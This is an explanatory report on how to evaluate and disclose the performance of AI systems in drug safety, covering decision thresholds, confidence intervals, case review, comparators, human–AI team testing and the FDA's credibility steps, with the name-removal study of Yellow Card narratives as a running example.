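A University of York entry in the oesophagus challenge shows how much a model's reported performance can depend on the decision threshold. The team tested its model on a fifth of the public training images, which it had held back, and reported an accuracy of 97.25%, a precision of 77.8% and a recall of 65.6%. These percentages match a set of 619 images, 32 of them abnormal, in which the model found 21 of the abnormal images and raised six false alarms. The team also reported that the same model had a precision of 8.9% at the threshold that finds at least 90% of abnormal images. This corresponds to 29 abnormal images found and 297 false alarms, so the model flags more than half of all images at that threshold.

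The better threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose missing a name is *k* times as harmful as masking an ordinary word. If the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of tokens with a score of 10% really are names, the system should mask any token whose probability of being a name exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). Meldau and colleagues had the system mask a token unless its score for "not a name" was above 0.9, so a 10% score for being a name was enough. With calibrated scores, that threshold would be right if missing a name were nine times as harmful as masking an ordinary word.

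They chose the threshold using hospital records, in which names are about 20 times as common as in the Yellow Card narratives, and don't present it as a judgement about harm. An organisation that adopted the tool would do better to start from its own view of how much harm each kind of error would cause. A drug agency that shares narratives with other agencies under a confidentiality agreement might accept more missed initials than one that publishes its narratives on a website.

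Net benefit is one measure that includes such a view. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives converted at the chosen rate, usually divided by the number of items. With *k* = 9, the name remover's score before that division is 155 − 127/9, or about 141 names. The version with added rules scores about 108, because its roughly 450 false alarms subtract more than the few extra names add. The rules become worthwhile only if a missed name is at least roughly 100 to 170 times as harmful as a needlessly masked word.

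*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) describes how to check such a score by comparing it with the net benefit of acting on everything and of acting on nothing. Here, masking nothing scores zero, and masking every word scores about −29,000 because it removes all the text along with the names. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so organisations with different priorities can find the result that applies to them.

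Composite scores also include an unstated judgement about how bad each kind of error is. The F1 score treats a missed name and a wrongly masked word as equally bad, so it gives BERT alone 67% and the version with rules 40%. Ebert and Milne object to F-scores because they don't correct for lucky guesses, and argue that the Peirce skill score, which is recall minus the false positive rate, is the only adequate measure for forecasts of rare and severe events. On this score the version with rules does better, at about 0.88 against 0.87, because the score effectively weights one missed name as heavily as 1,471 wrongly masked words, which is the ratio of non-names to names in the test. Ebert and Milne make a good case that the Peirce score measures skill, but few organisations would choose that weighting for masking text.

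The F1 score also does badly in medicine. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assessed 32 measures against two desirable characteristics, and F1 was the only one with neither. Accuracy and F1 are also "improper" at most clinically relevant thresholds, meaning a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with correct probabilities. The review instead recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. For a tool that only flags or doesn't flag, developers should at least publish the precision and recall behind any F-score, and preferably the four raw counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives), so that readers can decide how to weigh missed events against false alarms.

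### How many positives support the figure

A test of 263,451 tokens is very large for measuring the false positive rate, but recall is calculated from only 179 of them. The system caught 155 of those 179, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 91%. This interval is too narrow because the 179 tokens come from just 71 narratives. If the system fails to recognise an unusual name, it will probably miss both the first name and the surname, and miss them again when the name recurs. The system masked every name in 58 of the 71 narratives, or 82%, with an interval of about 71% to 89%.

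Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many narratives with names, so people would have to read about 20,000 random narratives. CIOMS recognises the trade-off between test set size and label quality, since having two people label everything doubles the cost, but it doesn't say how to settle it. At a minimum, developers can print the number of positives beside each percentage, because a reader who sees "87% (155/179)" can judge the uncertainty, as readers of Meldau and colleagues can.

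Small numbers of positives also make comparisons between systems less certain. The York team's recall of 65.6% comes from 32 abnormal images, so its interval runs from about 48% to 80%. When Jaspers and colleagues repeated the final ranking on their 1,000 resampled test sets, the winning team came first in 60% of them and the runner-up in 30%. A different sample of abnormal images could easily have produced a different winner, and a buyer comparing two vendors' leaflets could not see this unless the leaflets gave intervals.

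### Systems whose output varies between runs

All the figures so far rest on the assumption that a system always gives the same answer to the same input. A trained BERT model does, but generative large language models usually don't, and neither do some methods that group similar reports without human labels. CIOMS therefore treats stability, or how similar the results of repeated runs are, as a separate performance measure for such systems.

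Recall doesn't measure whether a system misses the same cases on every run. A language model that misses 24 of 179 names on every run has a recall of 87%, whether it misses the same 24 each time or a random 24. In the first case, its users could learn which names to look out for. In the second, about 42 names would get a different result from one run to the next.

Overall agreement between runs has the same flaw as accuracy. Two runs that each flagged 282 tokens, with none in common, would still agree on 99.8% of all tokens. The share of flagged items that both runs flagged is more informative, and here it would be zero.

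Developers can sometimes reduce the variation through the model's settings. They can also make a test repeatable by fixing the starting point of the random number generator, but CIOMS points out that this doesn't change the underlying instability and may not be possible with a proprietary model. A developer who fixes the starting point and reports a single run has measured one of many possible outcomes. Running the whole evaluation several times and reporting the range of precision and recall would take little extra work, since the human labels can be reused wherever the runs flag the same items.

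## What do examples of correct and incorrect output add?

The name remover's recall of 87% counts each of the 24 name tokens it missed equally, although some were initials and others belonged to somebody's full name. CIOMS illustrates the difference with two hypothetical misses. If the software leaves a full name in place after "Mr", users may lose trust in it even if recall is excellent, because the error looks so basic. If it leaves "AF" in place, even an expert may be unable to tell whether the letters are someone's initials or short for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The software may have been right, in which case its measured score is too low. (CIOMS names the score as precision, but a missed item lowers recall, so it presumably means recall.)

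Ambiguous cases like "AF" are common in drug safety. In the Drug Safety Matters podcast interview *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, Niklas Norén explains that even specialists can't always tell whether a report concerns a pregnant person, because the report leaves out too much. Better software can't remove these errors, so a buyer needs to know how many errors come from ambiguous reports and how many are plain mistakes.

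An error like the "Mr" one did occur in the name-removal study, where BERT missed part of a doctor's name that followed a title and the hand-written rules caught it. The rules also cause many more false alarms, but Meldau and colleagues suggest that users may still insist on the rules because errors this obvious can damage trust. They didn't test how users react, and the argument rests on a single record. Still, the example suggests a simple improvement, which is to keep the rule for titles and drop the rules that cause most of the false alarms.

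Correct output also varies in difficulty. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) measured this for software that decides whether two company names belong to the same corporate group, a task similar to finding duplicate reports. A method that compares short runs of letters never wrongly matched unrelated names paired at random, but it wrongly matched 4.6% of the unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word. Examples taken only from the random pairs would show none of these errors. Similarly, a reader would learn more about the name remover from seeing it mask "Johnson" in "Mr Johnson" and keep it in "Stevens-Johnson syndrome", a severe skin reaction, than from seeing it leave "headache" alone.

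### Reviewing every missed name

Meldau and colleagues counted the missed tokens and also reviewed all the errors. The reviewer, a domain expert on the team who did not yet know the software's design in detail, followed a guideline that the team had written beforehand. Of the 71 narratives that contained names, 13 still showed at least one name token after processing. The reviewer sorted these by whether a reader could identify the person.

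| What the missed text could reveal | Narratives | Printed examples, with invented names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity likely from the name alone | 1 | "Ramesh Patel" |
| Identity likely from the name and other details in the narrative | 2 | "Kaveson" |
| Identification unlikely | 10 | "SB", "deirdre" |

Only three of the 5,042 narratives gave serious cause for concern. Meldau and colleagues consider this good enough for routine use if the narratives go only to trusted parties within drug safety. That condition matters because "identification unlikely" depends on what the reader already knows, and a neighbour might recognise Deirdre from her illness.

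The number of leaks also grows with the size of the collection. The study drew on all 124,420 narratives that had arrived through the Yellow Card website and apps by late November 2020. At a rate of one in 5,042, a collection that size would contain about 25 names that identify someone directly. Because the estimate comes from a single case, its 95% confidence interval runs from fewer than one to nearly 140.

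The reviewer also checked how much clinical information the software had removed by mistake. He read the 156 narratives with at least one false alarm, first with the words masked and then with them revealed. With the words masked, he judged that 22% of these narratives were probably missing something clinically relevant. Once he had seen the words, the figure was 20%, which is about one in 160 of all the narratives in the test.

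Reading the masked version first is good practice, because recipients will see only that version. A reader who notices a gap can ask for the original, but one who doesn't may draw the wrong conclusion. The reviewer didn't always guess correctly, even though the percentages were similar. One printed example is a narrative that seemed complete until he saw that the masked text was relevant. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

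The review also revealed a detail that the recall figure did not show, which was that the only full name the software missed entirely was of Indian origin. This might mean that the software handles Indian names badly, so Meldau and colleagues put other names into the same narrative, including three combinations with an Indian first name and surname, their own names, "John Smith" and "Jane Smith". The software masked them all, except for the "John" in "John Smith". It also masked the missed name when they moved it to a different narrative. They concluded that the particular combination of name and context had caused the error.

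This makes it unlikely that the software fails on Indian names in general, but Meldau and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of substitutions can't show whether it misses them somewhat more often than other names. An organisation with many reports from India would need a test set with many more Indian names. The review is also limited because one person made all the judgements, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

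### How to choose the cases

Norén and colleagues, two of whom worked on the name-removal study, propose "structured case-level examination" as a complement to statistical evaluation, along with a checklist for organisations that buy or develop AI systems for finding rare events. They apply their framework to three drug safety tasks: using hand-written rules to find reports about pregnancy, detecting duplicates and removing names.

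The name-removal study had few enough errors to review them all, but a system that makes thousands of errors needs a method for choosing examples. CIOMS asks developers for "representative" examples, but its disclosure list includes no method for selecting them.

A developer who picks examples by hand can print the most impressive successes and the most forgivable errors, giving a wrong overall impression even though every example is genuine. Drawing at random from all the output avoids this but tends to miss the errors when they are rare. The name remover left 97% of narratives untouched, and 100 narratives drawn at random would have a 77% chance of containing no missed name. Drawing separately from the correct flags, the false alarms and the misses is better.

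Even fairly selected examples give imprecise estimates when there are few of them. Three of the 13 narratives with missed names (23%) could identify someone, but the confidence interval is 5% to 54%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 positives are enough to estimate recall to within about ten percentage points. By the same calculation, 100 errors are enough to estimate the share that are serious with similar precision.

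Developers can also mislead by deciding after the test which errors count. In three of the 13 narratives, it is doubtful that the missed text was a name (for example, "Person A"). Meldau and colleagues had labelled these as names to be on the safe side, and they kept the labels. Dropping them would have been easy to justify, and would have raised the share of narratives with every name masked from 82% to about 85%. But a developer who removes doubtful errors should also check for doubtful successes.

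Misses are the hardest errors to sample because they are hidden among the cases the system did not flag. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes a search of police crash reports for pregnant people. To find reports the search had missed, the researchers used an AI model to screen a random sample of 499,306 reports that the search had not picked out. The model flagged 45, and 14 of the 42 checked further were real misses. This method is a practical way to find examples in a very large collection, but it cannot find reports that both the search and the model overlooked.

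A fair procedure for something like the name remover could have five steps:

1. Write the selection rule and the review guideline before anyone sees the test results.
2. Review every error of a given type if there are 100 or fewer, and otherwise draw 100 at random.
3. Draw a similar number of correct results, including items that the system rightly left alone although they resemble positives.
4. Publish the total beside each example, such as "one of 13 narratives with a missed name".
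5. Label any example chosen for another reason, such as its severity.

The random draw should be repeatable. *MCPHunt* (2026), which tests whether AI agents leak planted secrets, is a good example. Its detector finds only exact copies of the secrets, so the researchers drew 150 of the runs it had passed as clean and checked them for partial or paraphrased leaks. They published the random generator's starting number and a digital fingerprint of the list they drew from, so anyone with the data can draw the same 150 runs. Someone could still try several starting numbers and keep the sample with the best results, so a developer should also commit to the number before the test.

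### Examples from patient records

Examples from real case reports can reveal patients' identities. Meldau and colleagues printed real narratives but replaced the names, places, dates and ages with invented ones, and used placeholders for drugs and medical facilities. Changing only the names would not have been enough, because an unusual illness combined with an age and a town can identify someone.

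Invented details can change what an example shows. The paper prints "Ramesh Patel" in place of the full name that the software missed, but the software masked "Ramesh Patel" when the researchers put it into the same narrative. A reader who ran the printed text through the software therefore probably wouldn't see the error. Readers can work this out because the paper also reports the name-swapping test. A developer should rerun the system on the altered text and state whether the error still occurs, or look for a stand-in that reproduces it.

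The alteration also has to preserve whatever caused the error. For example, vigiMatch2025 missed a duplicate because the man's recorded ages conflicted. Replacing the ages with a single invented one would remove the conflict, whereas subtracting five years from each would keep it.

Wholly invented cases carry the least privacy risk, but developers should label them as illustrations. They can show a type of error without giving any evidence of how the system behaves on real reports. To assess that, outside experts need access to the records under controlled conditions. The Yellow Card narratives are not public, but researchers can request them from Meldau and colleagues, with permission from the UK medicines regulator. CIOMS recognises that sharing test sets helps others reproduce results but may breach patients' privacy.

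### Text with no single right answer

The errors discussed so far have been misses or false alarms, but software that writes text can also invent content. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record deidentification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues compared systems for removing personal details from hospital records and found that several of the smaller language models produced hallucinated text. An invented detail in a summary or translation may be much harder to spot than a name left unmasked, and there are many acceptable ways to write both kinds of text.

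Developers often score generated text by comparing it with a human-written version. CIOMS mentions BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure similarity in meaning. Suppose the human summary reads "The patient did not faint again after stopping the tablet". One system writes "The patient fainted again after stopping the tablet", and seven of its eight words appear in the human version. Another writes "No further syncope once treatment ended", using the medical term for fainting, and shares no words with it. The first system scores much higher on wording, although it reverses the meaning. The mistake is serious because symptoms that stop when a patient stops taking a drug suggest that the drug caused them.

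CIOMS also mentions measuring whether the text retains key details, but this would miss the error too if it only checked for the tablet and the fainting. BERTScore would recognise the synonyms in the second summary, but might still score the first one highly because nearly all of its content matches.

CIOMS therefore still regards human evaluation as the gold standard. Experts can rate each text against its source, and the ratings are most useful if they record omissions, inventions and contradictions separately from fluency. With a single mark out of five, a well-written summary that reverses a fact could score the same as a clumsy but correct one.

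In a blinded preference test, experts see two texts produced from the same source, without knowing which system wrote which, and choose the better one. The order should vary at random, so that a habit of choosing the text on the left doesn't favour one system. If experts prefer a system's text in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from about 50% to 69%, so its lead could be close to zero. The test also doesn't measure either text against an absolute standard. If two summaries both left out the patient's other medicines, the experts would still have to choose one.

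CIOMS also suggests measuring how well people complete a task with the system's output. For a summary, that could mean checking whether assessors reach the same conclusion from it as from the full report. This takes more work, but it is the only one of these methods that shows whether an omission affects a decision. Software that groups similar reports also has no answer key, but experts can test it by trying to spot an unrelated report deliberately added to a group. If they can't, the group probably wasn't coherent.

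Expert time is expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. CIOMS advises using a strong model, ideally a different one from the model under evaluation, and says that the judge typically needs calibration against human ratings. In practice, experts rate a sample of the same texts, and the developer measures how many of the errors they found the judge also finds (its detection rate) and how many sound texts it wrongly flags (its false alarm rate). The share of texts that really contain an error is then approximately:

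true share = (share flagged by the judge − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Correcting for a judge's errors can change an estimate substantially. In the *MCPHunt* check, a single language model judged that 8.0% of the 150 runs contained a leak that the detector had missed. If that judge caught 70% of real leaks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean runs, the true share would be about 6%. If it caught 50% and wrongly flagged 1%, the true share would be about 14%. The check had no second judge for comparison. *MCPHunt* states that the 8.0% is not ground truth and that its confidence intervals leave out the judge's errors.

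Calibration is hardest for the most important errors. If one summary in 50 reverses an important fact, a calibration sample of 200 summaries will contain about four such errors, too few to show whether the judge can detect them. Developers could test the judge on added summaries with deliberate reversals, provided they report those results separately, since planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

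## What should a system's performance be compared with?

Before a drug company installs software to sort medical articles, its staff sort them by hand. Software that finds 95% of the relevant articles is better than staff who find 90% but worse than staff who find 99%. Every score therefore needs a comparator, which is the method, earlier system or human process against which the developer measures performance. Developers can answer different questions with different types of comparator.

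| Comparator | What a good result against it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method now in use | Switching to the system would not make the work worse | Whether a cheaper tool would do as well |
| Simple baseline, such as a keyword rule | The system's extra complexity is worth something | Whether either is good enough |
| Unaided experts | The system could do the task in their place | What happens when experts use it |
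| Experts working with the system | The planned way of working beats the present one | Whether other staff would do as well |
| Public test set | How the system ranks against others on the same data | How it performs on the organisation's own data |

CIOMS asks for comparisons with relevant methods "and/or" standard reference sets. A developer could therefore complete the benchmarks item using only a public test set, and a buyer could not tell from the results whether to switch from their current method.

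### The method now in use

People still do most of the reading of scientific articles for adverse events, according to Glaser, Raghu and colleagues at the drug company GSK (*Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*). To test a replacement for the first stage of this work at AstraZeneca, Park, Djelassi and colleagues (2024) ran a model on incoming articles while the company's safety teams sorted the same articles (*Validation of a Natural Language Machine Learning Model for Safety Literature Surveillance*). They chose recall as the main measure because the biggest risk was missing a safety signal. They found the model's recall comparable to the teams', and the company accepted the model only for products where they had shown "non-inferiority", meaning it was not worse than the manual process by more than a margin fixed in advance.

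It is harder to show that a model is non-inferior to staff than to show that their scores are similar. Suppose the model and the staff each find 90% of a product's relevant articles, and the company will accept a model up to five percentage points worse. With 30 relevant articles in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +15 points (treating the two results as independent), so the model could be much worse than the company allows. With 300 articles, the interval shrinks to just under five points either way, and the model passes. The model can therefore fail the test for a product with few relevant articles even if it works well on that product. Approving the model separately for each product keeps a good average from hiding such failures.

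The AstraZeneca design is strong because the model was tested on new articles under real conditions. But all the authors worked for the company, and they can't share the software, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

A comparison with staff also needs an independent answer key. If the key were the staff's own decisions, the staff would score 100% by definition and the model could not score higher. One solution is for separate experts to judge every article that the staff or the model picked. Articles that both missed remain unidentified, which inflates both recall figures but does not change their ratio.

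### Unaided experts

Whether AI outperforms experts can depend on the measure. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, eight experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored on average 27 points above the strongest specialised medical model, and the experts 37 points above it. But the best models outscored the experts on ratings of empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment. A developer could truthfully publish either result alone. The second result also seems to compare the best of 12 models with the average of eight experts, which favours the models.

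If a system can't match established human performance on its own, the CIOMS guidance calls for at least one manual step in the process, with a person fully in control of the final output.

### How a weak baseline flatters a new system

Disproportionality analysis is the usual way to search for drugs and events that are reported together unexpectedly often. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* describes a newer method that also considers how complete and recent the reports are, whether they include narratives and how many countries they come from. Disproportionality analysis is the natural comparator for this method, but its results depend on the threshold the analyst sets. The figures below are invented.

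| Method | Drug–event pairs flagged | Real signals found, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old method at its usual threshold | 200 | 45 |
| New method | 500 | 70 |
| Old method, with the threshold lowered until it flags 500 pairs | 500 | 66 |

The new method found 25 more signals than the old one in the first comparison and four more in the second. Most of the apparent gain came from flagging more pairs, which the old method could also have done. vigiMatch2025 had higher precision and recall than its predecessor, which is harder to achieve by flagging more pairs.

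Besides the choice of threshold, unequal tuning can put a baseline at a disadvantage. Developers may try dozens of versions of their own system but run the older one once with its default settings, or train only their own system on local data. CIOMS warns that complex comparators, including other AI models, need proper set-up and tuning for the task. A disclosure should state who tuned the baseline, on what data and with how much effort. It should also compare both systems at the same recall or the same number of flags. Where the two systems disagree, CIOMS suggests reading the individual cases, which can show what the new system does better.

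Simple baselines take little effort to add. Kostić and colleagues report that models predicting harm from antibiotics often have a higher AUROC than simple threshold rules, but that these models frequently perform worse when another hospital uses them. A fair test would run the model and the rule at a hospital that supplied no training data.

A trivial baseline can help readers interpret a figure. *Validation and Transparency in AI systems for pharmacovigilance* (Ohana, Sullivan and Baker, 2021) describes a system for screening medical literature that filtered out 55% of irrelevant articles on average at a target recall of 99%. Random filtering could remove only 1% of articles while keeping an expected 99% of the relevant ones, so the system is clearly far better than chance. A keyword rule would be a more demanding baseline.

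### Public reference sets in drug safety

Public test sets exist for only a few drug safety tasks. CIOMS cites three kinds.

| Kind of set | Examples | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Established adverse reactions | SIDER, a database of drug side effects; 200 annotated drug labels | Poor guide to finding new reactions; SIDER is out of date |
| Emerging safety signals | A "time-indexed" reference standard from 2014 | Experts may already know the answers |
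| Drug interactions | A 2022 set of clinically relevant interactions | Needs updating as new interactions emerge |

Dates make the second kind useful for testing signal detection. If regulators recognised a reaction in March 2013, an evaluator can run the method on reports received up to February 2013 and check whether it would have flagged the reaction. Without the date, the test may include reports that people sent because the reaction was already known.

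Keeping these sets current is a general problem. CIOMS notes that access to them over time is uncertain and that their upkeep varies. An old set makes a good system look worse than it is, because real reactions that became known after the last update count as false alarms. Suppose a method flags 100 drug–event pairs and 60 are in the set. Its measured precision is 60%, but if ten of the other 40 have since turned out to be real, the true figure is at least 70%. Kim and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often reported drug interactions that were absent from the reference standard. Kim and colleagues treat these as false alarms, which is probably right for most of them, but a reader can't be sure without knowing how current the standard was.

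CIOMS also points out that nobody can blind human experts to historical safety signals. An assessor who remembers that a drug was withdrawn for causing heart attacks will find that signal in the old reports with or without software. Language models have a similar problem because their training text may include news of the withdrawal. Cutting the database off at February 2013 doesn't remove what the model learned from later text. The cleanest solution is to test on new signals as they arise, although the evaluator may have to wait years to learn which ones were real.

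### Why a public benchmark score says little about a regulated task

A drug company that wants to use a language model will usually find plenty of published benchmark scores, but these rarely cover the company's task. Even *BioDEX* (2023), a public dataset made for drug safety, covers only part of the work. It tests whether a system can produce the final safety report from a medical article. By design, it leaves out the steps that staff follow in between, such as putting articles about serious events first because those reports are due within a strict time limit. Companies also face heavy fines for missing reports, so they need very high recall, and a good average score doesn't show that a system achieves it.

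The company also deploys the model with added instructions, documents to consult and checks on its output, and these additions can matter more than the choice of model. In one study reviewed by Kim and colleagues, retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant documents before it answers, raised accuracy on a data-retrieval task from 8.3% to 78.3%.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way people reach a model also changes its results. Most benchmark tests send questions through an API, the interface other software uses to reach a model, while most people use a chat window. The study put 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the API and the chat window, with web search on and off. The questions came from two benchmarks, BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which tests knowledge of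 safety. Each question was asked three times in each setup, for a total of 4,812 responses.

| Accuracy | API | Chat window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Web search lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, and on SafetyBench it reversed which route did better. The gap between the two routes on BBQ was small enough to be due to chance. Depending on the conditions, 6% to 21% of the questions got inconsistent answers across the three runs. With search on, the web pages cited by the two routes overlapped by only about 4%.

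Much of the disagreement between the API and the chat window was ordinary variation between runs. Answers from different routes disagreed only about two to three percentage points more often than repeated answers from the less consistent route. The study covered only one model family and no drug safety tasks. It is still useful to a company that tests a model through one route and gives its staff another, or that turns on web search after the test, because the published score is then for a different system from the one its staff use.

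### Chatbots alone and in people's hands

The gap can grow much larger when members of the public use the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study that used nearly every type of comparator on the same ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions a person in each scenario should consider.

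The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 simulated conversations.

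| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | Higher than people using the models | No significant difference |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who used chatbots, so its rate was at most about 48%. Disclosing only the models' own rate of 94.9% would have suggested a large benefit, even though people who used chatbots did worse than those who did not.

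Bean and colleagues used the conversations to find where performance was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when given the full scenario, so some information never reached them. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Performance was also lost after the models answered. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final answers were correct 39% of the time, so users were barely able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was advised to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

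Neither benchmark questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testing, predicted these results. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions as the scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions showed no relationship.

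The study has limits. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether users would benefit. Participants were acting out a written scenario, not worrying about their own symptoms. The scoring rule counted an answer as correct if any one condition matched, which favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. This may explain some of the gap between models and users, but it is less likely to explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users.

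Other studies found large gains. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students probably know better than the public which details matter, and a model can help more when people almost never find the answer without it. But even doctors don't reliably benefit. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' performance only slightly. In both studies, the AI alone did better than doctors using it.

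### How to test people and system together

CIOMS recommends testing the human–AI team when a system is meant to support human decisions, but acknowledges that people working in drug safety have little experience with such studies. It cites the AstraZeneca study as an example of evaluating the whole process. But as Park and colleagues describe it, the model and the teams worked separately, so the study doesn't measure what people do with the model's output.

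For example, a fuller test of software that extracts adverse events from documents would compare three arrangements on the same documents: staff alone, the software alone, and staff correcting the software's output. Half the staff could process one set of documents with the software and a second set without it, and the other half could do the reverse, so that nobody sees the same document twice. This also separates the effect of the software from differences in skill between the two halves.

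The number of people matters as much as the number of documents. If ten assessors each review 100 documents, the test has 1,000 decisions, but decisions by the same person resemble each other. A standard correction divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With *ρ* = 0.05, the 1,000 decisions carry about as much information as 168 independent ones. Fifty assessors reviewing 20 documents each would provide as much as about 513. A disclosure should show the range of results between individuals as well as the average.

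CIOMS also asks whether users can readily spot the system's errors. Two rates describe this: the share of wrong outputs that users correct (*c*) and the share of right outputs that they spoil by changing them (*s*). If the software alone is right with probability *a*, and a correction always produces the right answer, then:

team accuracy = *a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and users correct 40% of its errors. If users also wrongly change 3% of its right answers, their combined accuracy is 91.3%. If they wrongly change 5%, it is 89.5%, which is worse than the software alone. If the software is right 99% of the time, users who correct 40% of its errors improve accuracy only if they wrongly change fewer than about one right answer in 250.

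People also miss rare errors more often than common ones, as CIOMS notes. Developers who plant errors in a fifth of the test documents, when the real rate is one in 100, will therefore probably overestimate the share of errors users catch in practice. But at the real rate, 1,000 documents would contain only about ten errors, too few for a precise estimate. If users caught four of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 12% to 74%.

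Some errors never reach the user. Given 10,000 articles, of which 200 are relevant, a system that performs like the one Ohana and colleagues describe would discard 5,390 irrelevant articles and two relevant ones, leaving 4,608 for staff to read. If staff recognise 95% of the relevant articles they read, they would find 190 by reading everything and 188 with the system. The system more than halves the reading, and staff find two fewer relevant articles, though that loss could disappear if the lighter load makes them more careful. Users never see the discarded articles, so an evaluator has to check a sample of them, as with the crash reports.

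## How does a disclosure set the limits of use?

In the literature-screening example, staff still read every article the software selects. If the company stopped the reading and sent those articles straight to its database, the published recall would no longer apply to the process in use.

Every evaluation has conditions like this, and a disclosure that lists them shows where an organisation may use the system. The published results for vigiMatch2025, for example, support the following use.

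| Condition | What the evaluation supports |
| --- | --- |
| Intended task | Flagging pairs of reports that may describe the same case |
| Accepted inputs | VigiBase reports, from which countries have removed some details |
| Population | Reports on drugs, and on vaccines other than those against COVID-19, up to January 2023 |
| Decision threshold | The single threshold at which the developers measured precision and recall |
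| Human check | Not specified |

The empty last row matters because the software raises many false alarms. The threshold also limits use, so an agency that lowers it to catch more duplicates is no longer using the software as it was evaluated.

Drug regulators use the term "context of use" for a statement of the specific question an AI system helps to answer and the role its output plays in the answer. One model can have several contexts of use, and evidence for one may provide little support for another.

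### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out a seven-step method for judging whether a model is credible for a given context of use. It covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including the processing of adverse event reports. It does not cover drug discovery, or office uses, such as drafting a submission, that don't affect patient safety or the reliability of study results.

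Step 1 is to state the question. In the FDA's hypothetical example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so all participants in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. Some turned out to be at low risk, and the company wants a model to identify such participants. The question is which participants can go home after dosing.

Step 2 is to define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help to answer the question. Here the model classifies participants as high or low risk from their baseline characteristics and lab values, and that classification alone determines who goes home.

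Step 3 is to rate the model risk, which combines two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, whatever part the model played in it. Drug A rates high on both, so its model risk is high.

In the FDA's second example, an AI camera system checks the fill level of every vial of Drug B. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume of a sample from each batch before release. The FDA therefore rates the model influence as low and the model risk as medium.

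That rating looks generous. If the software passes one underfilled vial in every 1,000 and staff measure 20 vials per batch, the chance that their sample includes an underfilled vial is about 2%. Sampling would reveal a machine that underfills the whole batch, but the software is practically the only check for scattered faults.

Step 4 is to plan how to gather evidence in proportion to the risk. The FDA may ask for very little about some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may ask for everything on its list and more, and it expects stricter pass criteria. The list includes how the developer kept test data separate from development data, how well the test data match the context of use, and confidence intervals for all performance estimates. If a person works with the model, the evaluation should test them together.

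Steps 5 and 6 are to carry out the plan and to report the results, with any departures from it. Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company has five options:

- use other evidence alongside the model, so that the model has less influence
- test more rigorously or add development data
- introduce controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- reject or revise the context of use

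### How much evidence is enough?

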